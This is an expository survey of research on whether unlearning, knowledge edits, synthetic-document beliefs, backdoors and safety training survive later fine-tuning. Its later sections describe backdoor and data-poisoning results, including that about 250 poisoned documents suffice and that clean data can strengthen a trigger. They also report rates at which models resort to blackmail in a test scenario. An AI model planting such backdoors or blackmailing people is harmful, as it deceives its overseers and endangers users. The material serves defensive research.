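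Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge to the extent that the filter catches the unwanted text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without text on dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models treated with existing post-training methods could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

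A filtered model can still learn the subject later, as in the last section's Wikipedia experiment. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The main practical drawback is that a developer has to choose which subjects to filter before pretraining, while unlearning and distillation can deal with problems found afterwards.

### Re-applying the change after each round of training

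A developer who keeps control of the weights has a cheaper option, which is to let training undo the unlearning and then repeat it. McKinney and colleagues store the difference between the weights before and after unlearning and add it to the model after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Reapplying the stored unlearning update takes one addition and doesn't need the forget set again. It lowered accuracy on the biology questions even in models that the researchers had just fine-tuned on part of the forget set. The stored K-FADE update worked considerably better than the stored RMU and ELM updates.

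The formula treats the fine-tuned and unlearned models as trained separately from the same base model. A developer could therefore keep training the version that still has the knowledge and add the weight change from unlearning before each release. If the model in training already contains that change, adding it again could alter the weights too much.

McKinney and colleagues tested this after only 200 steps of fine-tuning. K-FADE calculates its update from the slope and curvature at the old weights, so the stored difference will probably fit less well after a long training run, and the developer may need to recalculate it. The re-applied update suppresses the knowledge but does not necessarily remove it. Suppression can be enough for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and runs the resulting models on its own computers, because it can add the update after each customer's training.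 If the weights are public, other people who fine-tune them have no reason to re-apply the update.

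## Facts, beliefs and backdoors added during training

Developers also use later training to correct a fact in a model, give it a set of values or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers may add a hidden behaviour. Some of these changes fade within a few hundred steps of unrelated training, while others last through a whole post-training run.

### How editing methods write a fact

*Knowledge editing* changes individual facts without retraining the model. *Locate-and-edit* methods start by looking for the place where the model stores a fact. One of them, ROME, traced facts to feedforward layers in the middle of the network, according to *MEMOIR* (2025). ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one such layer as a lookup table. A subject such as "Windows Mobile 6.5" produces an input vector $k^*$, the *key*, and $W$ turns it into an output vector, the *value*. ROME searches for a value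 $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that the key produces that value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*},$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change in the layer's output on ordinary text as small as possible. MEMIT extends the method to several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

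Later training can spoil this lookup by changing $\hat W$. It can also change the earlier layers, so that the same subject produces a different key. If the key changes by $\Delta$, the output changes by $\hat W\Delta$, even when $\hat W$ stays frozen.

### Edited facts under fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts that a model had learned in pretraining. They chose facts that the model already knew with confidence, changed 50 of them to false answers and left 100 others alone. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, after removing any text that shared key words with either set, so nothing in the data contradicted the edits. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions and answers, the shares of facts still in place were:

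| Editing method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the weight change | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With the editing method MALMEN, fine-tuning affected edited facts much more than pretrained ones, although both ended with about the same score. The score for edited facts fell from 100% to 81.5% during fine-tuning. The score for pretrained facts had already dropped to about 80% when the edit was made, and fine-tuning hardly changed it.

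Wen and Zhang also tested GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, by training it further on four kinds of data. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edited facts when the later data were web text, film reviews or instructions. When the later data were other facts in the same sentence form as the edits, models edited with ROME kept the most. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to one format, so training on a different format disturbs it. Models edited with MEMIT, which wrote ten facts at a time, kept fewer than those edited with ROME.

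In one example, GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". ROME changed this to "Apple", with a probability of 0.992. Further training on web text lowered the probability of "Apple" to 0.297 after 0.4 passes through the text and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes. "Microsoft" never returned to the top three answers, and the model settled on "Intel", with a probability of about 0.25. Models that lost an edit usually gave another answer of the same kind, not the original one. ROME had therefore removed the old fact more durably than it had added the new one.

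*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method. The editing methods included AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. The table shows how often edits succeeded in models with 100 edited facts, before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, while full fine-tuning updates all of them.

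| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Full fine-tuning left nearly all the edits in GPT-J working but disabled most of those in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger feedforward matrices protect its edits, but a comparison of so few models can't establish that. Edits made in larger batches were usually less likely to survive. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the edits' success rate from 96.6% to 66.5%.

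The LoRA results also show that an edit can stop working without being overwritten. The edited weights are unchanged, and removing the adapter would restore the edited model exactly. AlphaEdit's losses are surprising if edits in flat directions last. A likely explanation is that its directions are flat for the knowledge the model already had but not for the new data.

The edits that survived fine-tuning typically had common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while those that disappeared tended to have rarer ones. A few edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between edits in the same batch, where one edit suppresses another's answer until fine-tuning erases the first edit.

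### Freezing the edited layers

In Wen and Zhang's experiments, freezing the layer that held an edit helped the edit survive fine-tuning, as expected if fine-tuning damages edits by changing that layer. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and then fine-tuned only the layers after a chosen point. The later that point, the more edited facts survived. When only the layers after the 40th could change, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. In a separate test, they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five adjacent layers at a time. The fewest edited facts survived when those five layers were centred on layer 10.

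Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for facts edited into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit. They counted an edit as successful if the model ranked the new answer above the old one, and tested each fact in its original wording and in paraphrases.

| Layers fine-tuned | 100 edits, original wording | 100 edits, paraphrases | 1,000 edits, original wording | 1,000 edits, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
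| All | 98.0% | 93.0% | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Other layers only | 72.0% | 64.0% | 60.3% | 54.4% |

Freezing only the edited layers lost far more edits than training every layer. Cheng and colleagues argue that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more to fit the new data. The lookup formula points to another possible reason, which is that the key may have changed. Cheng and colleagues trained all the layers outside the edited ones, including any that came before them, whereas Wen and Zhang's first experiment also froze every layer that helped to produce the key. The studies also used different models, editing methods and numbers of edits, so the cause of the disagreement isn't settled. Freezing everything up to and including the edit looks safer than freezing the edited layers alone, but it leaves less of the network able to learn.

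With 1,000 edits and all layers trained, success fell by 9 points in the original wording and by 19 in paraphrases. Testing only with the sentence used for editing can therefore overstate how much of the fact remains. If pretrained facts last because they appeared in varied wording, editing with several wordings might help edits last, but Wen and Zhang didn't test this.

### Facts that appear a few times in pretraining

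Ordinary training builds up a fact through small changes, one each time the fact appears. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how long each change lasts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, from checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, using the original data and optimizer state. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into this data. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in the same words or in a new paraphrase each time.

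After every exposure, the log probability of the correct answer rose quickly, peaked within 50 steps, and then declined. The delay before the peak comes from momentum. Chang and colleagues describe the decline by the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}, \qquad R(t_1)-R(t_2)\approx a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

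where $\ell$ is the log probability and $a$ is the rate of forgetting. Under this rule, the model loses as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The researchers call it a power law, although the fitted curve is logarithmic and reaches zero after a finite time. If a fact recurs less often than that, they argue, each gain disappears before the next arrives and the model never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts.

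Repeating the same words produced larger gains than paraphrasing did, but the gains usually faded faster. By step 2,000 the two had ended up at similar levels. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the forgetting rates were:

| What the test required | Same words, 500 billion tokens | Paraphrases, 500 billion tokens | Same words, 1.5 trillion tokens | Paraphrases, 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
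| Completing an exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Completing a reworded sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

These figures give only modest support to the idea that varied wording makes knowledge durable. At the later checkpoint, training on paraphrases made no difference when the test reworded single sentences, and gave worse results when it combined several. However, ten paraphrases are far fewer than the wordings in which a well-known fact appears in pretraining.

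The model also forgot facts repeated in the same words more slowly at the later checkpoint, but only because the learning rate was lower by then. When the researchers trained all the checkpoints at the same constant rate, this advantage disappeared. The checkpoint's age also made no significant difference to the immediate gain from each exposure, although a larger model gained more than a smaller one.

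Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 sequences increased the gain from each exposure but made the gain fade faster. With the smaller batch, the gain was estimated to disappear completely dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens of later text. This is probably partly because the smaller batch requires 16 times as many updates to cover the same amount of text. A fact added during small-batch fine-tuning may therefore fade after much less later text than one added during pretraining.

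### Beliefs installed with synthetic documents

A developer who wants a belief to last can use *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The developer generates many documents that take the belief for granted, such as news articles and company reports, and trains the model on them as if they were ordinary text. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beliefs added this way survive post-training.

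Nutter and colleagues continued training the Qwen3-14B base model on a mixture of web text and documents about an AI model with a strong concern for animal welfare. The documents also mentioned invented companies and people. They then post-trained the model on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. A matched control model went through both stages with web text in place of the documents.

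For comparison, they trained the finished control model on the documents, with no further training afterwards. They also tried *grafting*, which adds the stored effect of the documents to the finished control model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{control, post-trained}} + (\theta_{\text{documents, mid-trained}} - \theta_{\text{control, mid-trained}}).$$

McKinney and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to re-apply unlearning. The scores below are out of 100. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

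| Model | Belief that the documents' invented entities exist | Expression of the animal-welfare value | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 53 | 29 | 82 |
| Documents in mid-training, then post-training | 94–95 | 46 | 92 |
| Documents after post-training | 94–95 | 66 | 3 |
| Graft | 94–95 | 72 | 65 |

Post-training seems to have left the belief intact, since it was as strong afterward as in the two models that had no later training. The value was weaker, at 17 points above the control compared with 43 for the graft. This gap doesn't show that post-training weakened the value, because there is no score from just before post-training, and an update added at the end could have more effect than it did in the model where it was learned. Still, it would make sense for post-training to affect the value more than the belief, because examples of chat and programming don't address whether an invented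 company exists, but they do train how the assistant responds, and the value is expressed in those responses. The post-training used 200,000 examples, a small fraction of what commercial developers use, and included no reinforcement learning after the belief was installed.

The mid-trained model also had the fewest side effects. It was 5 points more likely than the control to treat unrelated made-up names as real, compared with 50 points for the graft and 61 for the model trained on the documents last.

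Nutter and colleagues found clearer erosion in a 120-billion-parameter model, Nemotron Super. Cho and colleagues had mid-trained one copy of the model on documents about a constitution (a written statement of the values the model should have) and a control copy on generic text. One test simulated a situation where the model could resort to blackmail. The table shows how often it did.

| Stage | Control | Constitutional documents in mid-training | Graft |
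|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 19% | 0% | – |
| After instruction tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The benefit of the documents over the control was 19 points at first, 5.5 after instruction tuning and 12.5 after reinforcement learning. The 19-point figure comes from Cho and colleagues and the other two from Nutter and colleagues, so part of the change could reflect differences in how they ran the test. The control also shows that post-training by itself made blackmail more common, so forgetting does not explain the whole rise from 0% to 32.5%.

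The graft almost eliminated blackmail because it added the update after the training that could have eroded it. Nutter and colleagues didn't train the grafted model any further, so its low blackmail rates don't show that the update is durable. They suggest grafting mainly as a low-compute way to preview what documents would do in mid-training. But in this model, the preview greatly overestimated how much of the effect would remain after post-training.

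A stored update doesn't always work at its original strength. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. When they added the resulting update to the post-trained version, 0.13% of answers were misaligned, compared with 15.0% when they trained the post-trained version directly. Tripling the update raised the share to 15.8%.

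### Behaviour tied to a rare trigger

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Backdoors are the best-known additions that survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported that backdoors they had trained into language models persisted through safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that several kinds of harmful material placed in pretraining data still had measurable effects after post-training.

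Later training rarely removes a backdoor because its examples rarely contain the trigger. Suppose the hidden behaviour has strength $b$, and a share $p$ of later examples contain the trigger and penalise the behaviour with a loss of $\tfrac12 b^2$. The average loss is then $\tfrac12 p\,b^2$. Its curvature along $b$ is $p$, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction when the trigger is rare. With a step size of 0.1, the behaviour halves in about 7 steps if every example contains the trigger. If one in a million does, it takes about 6.9 million steps, and if none does, training does not reduce $b$. Safety training has the same problem because it can penalise only what the model does on the prompts it includes.

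The calculation assumes that $b$ has weights of its own. In a real network, training on other inputs changes shared weights, and weight decay shrinks all the weights. Wen and Zhang made sure that no later example mentioned the edited facts, but most of ROME's edits still disappeared. A behaviour can therefore be lost without any gradient against it if it isn't robust to incidental changes elsewhere in the network. A backdoor learned from many examples may be more robust than a fact written into one layer, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

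Diluting the harmful examples with ordinary data isn't a reliable defence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data they were mixed with. But a backdoor that withstands this mixing could still fade during long training on clean data afterwards.

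Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on examples meant to link a name to a harmless habit, answering in German. Models trained only on these examples never answered in German. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task without the name, the models answered in German in up to 72% of tests that mentioned the name and in none that didn't. The extra training steps weren't the cause, because training on the original examples alone for as many steps had no such effect.

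Adding clean examples to the training data also strengthened harmful behaviour triggered by an instruction. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that asked for it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 15.7% when the training data also included clean examples. With an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near that of the model before this training. In an image classifier, clean examples raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

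Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always appear together, so these examples alone can't determine which one the habit depends on. Training links the habit mostly to the task, because the task is the larger part of the input and linking the habit to it requires a smaller change in the weights. Clean examples contain the task without the habit, so only the trigger can then explain the habit. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

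These experiments mixed both kinds of data in one run, so they don't show whether clean data that arrives later would strengthen a weak backdoor in the same way. They also show that a backdoor can fade during training. When the researchers trained all the weights of one model instead of a LoRA adapter, it learned to answer in German, but in most runs it had stopped doing so by the later passes through the data.

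Later training on good examples can also limit a bad behaviour to certain prompts without removing it. According to Clarke and colleagues, Dubiński and others had found that further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless data suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but that the misalignment came back when prompts resembled the original training data. A model trained this way can pass ordinary safety tests and still have a backdoor that nobody planted on purpose.

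### Whether alignment drifts back towards pretraining

Backdoors suggest that additions made after pretraining can be hard to remove. But Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that alignment can be easy to remove, because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency *elasticity*.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing data, since predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it gives priority to whatever makes up most of its data. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of further data. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly it compresses them, then under the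 paper's assumptions

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \quad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

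The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, with each weighted by its size. It doesn't account for the optimizer, the learning rate or the order of training. In practice, alignment data comes after pretraining and often looks very different from the pretraining text, and the model may fit it closely despite its small size. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect fragility but doesn't predict the result of a particular fine-tuning run.

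In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points in fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training backwards, with a later version learning from an earlier one's answers, always gave a lower training loss than training forwards, which they call *resistance* to alignment. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards in one comparison, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another.

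They also tested whether more thoroughly aligned models revert faster, an effect called *rebound*. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better, declined faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites this framework to explain why fine-tuning so easily damages alignment.

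But the later data in the rebound experiments directly opposed the alignment. The experiments therefore show that a few opposing examples can undo it, not that models drift back during neutral training. Plain gradient descent would also produce a faster initial decline, because a model that starts further from its new target has a steeper slope to follow. This wouldn't explain why the more thoroughly aligned models ended up worse, so that result is stronger evidence for rebound than the faster decline.

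Other results fit the theory less well. When Wen and Zhang's edits faded, the models usually gave a third answer instead of returning to the one from pretraining. In the blackmail test, the control model got worse during post-training even though it had no constitutional training to lose.

### When safety data enters pretraining

If alignment is fragile because it comes late and in small amounts, developers could start it during pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received safety data from the start. The others began with text that a filter had rated safe, and received safety data after 20% or 60% of the run, or not at all. The safety data consisted of harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful web pages rewritten to explain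 the danger. In some versions, a special tag also marked harmful text.

The researchers gave all the models the same post-training and then fine-tuned them for one pass on school mathematics problems. The effect of timing was clearest after this fine-tuning. According to the paper's main account of the results, the model that had received safety data from the 20% point resisted harmful requests best with ordinary text generation. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives the best range as 20% to 60%, and a chart caption gives it as 0% or 20%, so all three agree only on 20%.

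When the model used the harmful-text tag to steer away from unsafe continuations as it wrote, starting at 0% worked best instead. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had seen the tag from the beginning. Sam and colleagues suggest that it helps to reinforce the link between the tag and harmful content throughout pretraining, whereas refusals may take hold better once a model has learned general language and facts. They didn't test either explanation.

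Before post-training, the model that never received safety data was the least safe under ordinary generation, although it had trained only on safe text. Adding safety data early didn't reduce general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2% for the model that received safety data from the start, 36.7% and 35.6% for those that first received it 20% and 60% of the way through training, and 36.1% for the one that never did.

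An earlier start also means more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues point out that more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But once the safety data was added, it stayed in the mixture until pretraining ended, so the experiment compares starting times and doesn't show how long the effects of early safety data would last if training continued without it.

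## Temporary changes to the training process

Unlike the safety data in the last section, some changes to training end before the run does. Researchers may raise the weight decay for a few hundred steps, blur the training images at the start, or delete a concept during fine-tuning and restore it before release. While such a change is in place, it constrains the network as a permanent one would. After it ends, its effect lasts only if further training doesn't lead the network to the solution it would have reached without the change.

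### How a lifted pressure can leave a mark

Suppose two features always appear together in the training data, as the birds and their backgrounds did. Their contributions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight of equal size, and training pushes $f_1 + f_2$ towards 1. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, both contributions grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays constant. If they start equal, each ends at 0.5.

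Now apply weight decay of strength $\omega$ to the first feature's weights for a while. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{f_1}{f_2} = \frac{f_1(0)}{f_2(0)}\,e^{-2\omega\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps under pressure times the step size. With $\omega = 1$ and 110 steps of size 0.01, the ratio falls to about 1 to 9. After the decay stops, training brings the sum to 1 but doesn't restore the ratio, so the network ends with $f_1 = 0.1$ and $f_2 = 0.9$. It fits the training data as well as an undisturbed network does, but it responds differently to an input that contains only one of the features.

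The result changes if the data also include examples of the first feature alone, with a target of 0.5. Only $f_1 = f_2 = 0.5$ fits all of these examples, so both networks end there, and the only effect of the pressure is to make training take somewhat longer.

In this example, a pressure has the same effect on the ratio whether it comes early or late, as long as the step size is constant. In experiments on real networks, early pressures often have a larger effect.

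### Early regularisation, blurred pictures and a suppressed attention pattern

*Regularisation* is any measure that discourages a network from memorising its training data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers for 200 epochs and switched regularisation on or off partway through. They tested weight decay and *data augmentation*, which randomly crops and flips the pictures. Stopping either one after about 100 epochs did not measurably reduce final accuracy. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 instead of at the start raised the final test error from 5% to 7%, even though from then on the network trained on the same loss as one regularised throughout.

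The weights kept moving after each switch, so the networks weren't stuck. The researchers conclude that regularisation matters because it steers the early phase of training towards a region with many good solutions. Their learning-rate schedule may also explain part of the weight-decay result. Each step of decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which fell by 3% per epoch. The first 100 epochs therefore supplied about 95% of the decay in a full run, while the last 150 supplied 22%. The researchers also applied weight decay for just 50 epochs at different times. The middle column here is calculated from their schedule.

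| Epochs with weight decay | Share of a full run's decay | Gain in accuracy over no weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 78% | 1.92 points |
| 25–75 | 37% | 1.39 points |
| 50–100 | 17% | 0.24 points |

Later windows helped less, but they also applied much less decay, so either the timing or the amount of decay could explain the difference. A test with a constant learning rate could have separated the two explanations, but it was inconclusive because the network didn't converge. Data augmentation had about the same effect whichever 50-epoch window it was used in.

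Experiments with blurred pictures give stronger evidence that timing itself matters, because timing also had an effect when the learning rate was constant. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) shrank training pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again to remove fine detail. After a set number of epochs, they switched to sharp pictures and trained for 160 more, so every network saw as many sharp pictures as the control. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times the control's. Blurring the pictures for 40 epochs did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none late in training.

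Networks recovered quickly, however, after early training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting damage than blurring them, perhaps because a network can learn to classify blurred pictures without using fine detail but can't learn anything about pictures from noise. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights. Blur shifted this dependence to the top layers. The dependence moved back towards the middle layers if sharp pictures returned early, but hardly changed if they returned late.

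Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, suppressed one internal pattern in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps into ordinary training, some attention heads abruptly begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model's grammar then improves sharply, as measured by BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. The researchers suppressed the pattern by penalising attention between such words, either throughout training or only at the start.

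| Suppression of the pattern | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| First 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Brief suppression led to a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Even then, the predictions of models trained with and without suppression differed more than those of ordinary runs with different random seeds.

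Suppressing grammatical attention for longer did more damage. Without this pattern, the model began to rely on more distant context at about 6,000 steps. If the penalty continued past that point, grammatical attention no longer rose abruptly once the penalty was lifted. Lifting the penalty during the shift to distant context produced the worst models. Chen and colleagues describe the block as long-term, but their comparison at 300,000 steps doesn't include a model that was temporarily suppressed for this long.

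### Branching a run to see when its outcome is fixed

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when the outcome of a run becomes fixed. They copied a network at step $k$ and trained both copies to the end, with the data in different random orders and with different random crops and flips. They then mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions,

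$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

and looked for a *barrier*, a rise in error along the line between the two networks:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E(\theta(\alpha)) - \tfrac12\big(E(\theta_A)+E(\theta_B)\big).$$

If the barrier is close to zero (at most 2 percentage points in the paper), the networks are *linearly mode connected*. Random differences after step $k$ then no longer affect which connected region training reaches.

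When they copied the networks before any training, the mixed networks did no better than guessing in all but the smallest case. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the barrier disappeared for one network when they copied it after 1.5% of training, and for another after 3%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, they had to wait until 16% to 20% of training. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the full training time for every copy and got indistinguishable results.

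In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive version of this test. They slightly changed the weights of one copy and kept the data order and all other randomness identical. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. By 0.5% of the way through, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, a barrier appeared only if the change was about 10% of the size of the initial weights. Deleting many units can be a much larger change than that, so such an edit could still redirect a network that is stable under ordinary randomness.

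More pretraining didn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining.

Branching tests whether a run is sensitive to a particular kind of disturbance. A network can be insensitive to the order of its data and still be sensitive to a change in what the data contain. The CIFAR-10 networks of Frankle and colleagues became stable to data order within the first 3% of training, but in the experiments of Achille and colleagues, blurring the images was still harmful around epoch 30, well past that point.

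A barrier is also an imperfect sign of whether two networks compute different things. If a network with weights $(a,b)$ outputs $ab$ and is trained with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give the same output and zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is 0.5. In the example with two features, the disturbed and undisturbed networks use the features very differently, but the loss halfway between their weights is only about 0.0014. A test for lasting effects therefore also has to compare the networks' outputs on inputs where the possible solutions differ.

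### A pulse, a pause and a replaced output layer

Researchers can measure the effect of a deliberate change to training by comparing the run with a matched control branch, as Truong did after tripling weight decay for 200 steps (described in the first section). At 500 steps, the effect on test loss typically varied by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints, but by only about 1.25 between repeats from the same checkpoint. The variation between checkpoints was even larger at 2,000 steps, so the effects of the temporary increase hadn't disappeared by then.

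All the checkpoints came from before test accuracy first reached 95%, so they don't show that the final networks differed. Every ordinary run reached 100% within 30,000 steps, so the pulse may have changed only when the network learned the general rule for modular arithmetic.

In *Training, learning and inference*, Wang (2026) found that pausing updates to the weights or the optimizer of a small language model delayed a capability but did not prevent it from forming. The delays in three tests were 1,800, 800 and 1,100 steps. Changing the cap on gradient size did not produce the same delays. Wang also found that the effect of the same update depended on the training state it was applied to, which is another reason the same pressure can have different effects at different times.

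Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, changed the weights once instead of applying a pressure for a period. They trained image classifiers on data with many wrong labels. Such networks classify new pictures fairly well at first, but get worse as they memorise the errors. Their internal activations often still separate the true classes better than their answers do. At epoch 40, the researchers replaced the output weights with the main direction of each class's activations in the last hidden layer, then resumed ordinary training on the same faulty labels for 60 epochs.

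Accuracy on new pictures typically rose at once and then, in many cases, fell again as training continued. It usually stayed above the accuracy of the untouched run, but the results varied:

- Two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, lost little of the gain when the share of wrong labels was low or moderate.
- A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 soon followed much the same path as the untouched run.
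- A simpler network on CIFAR-10, with 80% of its labels randomised, ended up worse than the untouched run.

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. One would expect the decline when the wrong labels still reward memorisation. A network can also relearn a behaviour without reversing an edit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that behaviour recovered although training reversed less than 0.3% of the edit to the weights.

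### Pressures removed before deployment

Fine-tuning data can teach both a useful skill and an unwanted trait. For example, training on insecure code can cause the same kind of broad misbehaviour as the bad medical advice in the last section. Several methods make a change during fine-tuning so that the model learns less of the trait, then undo the change before deployment.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, deletes the directions for an unwanted concept from the residual stream while the model trains. No gradient flows back through the deleted directions, so training favours solutions that don't use them. If the model can fit the data without the concept, it may keep such a solution when the directions are restored. But if the data require the concept, training favours rebuilding it elsewhere in the model, as happened when the projection was permanent.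 *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares this method with others of its kind.

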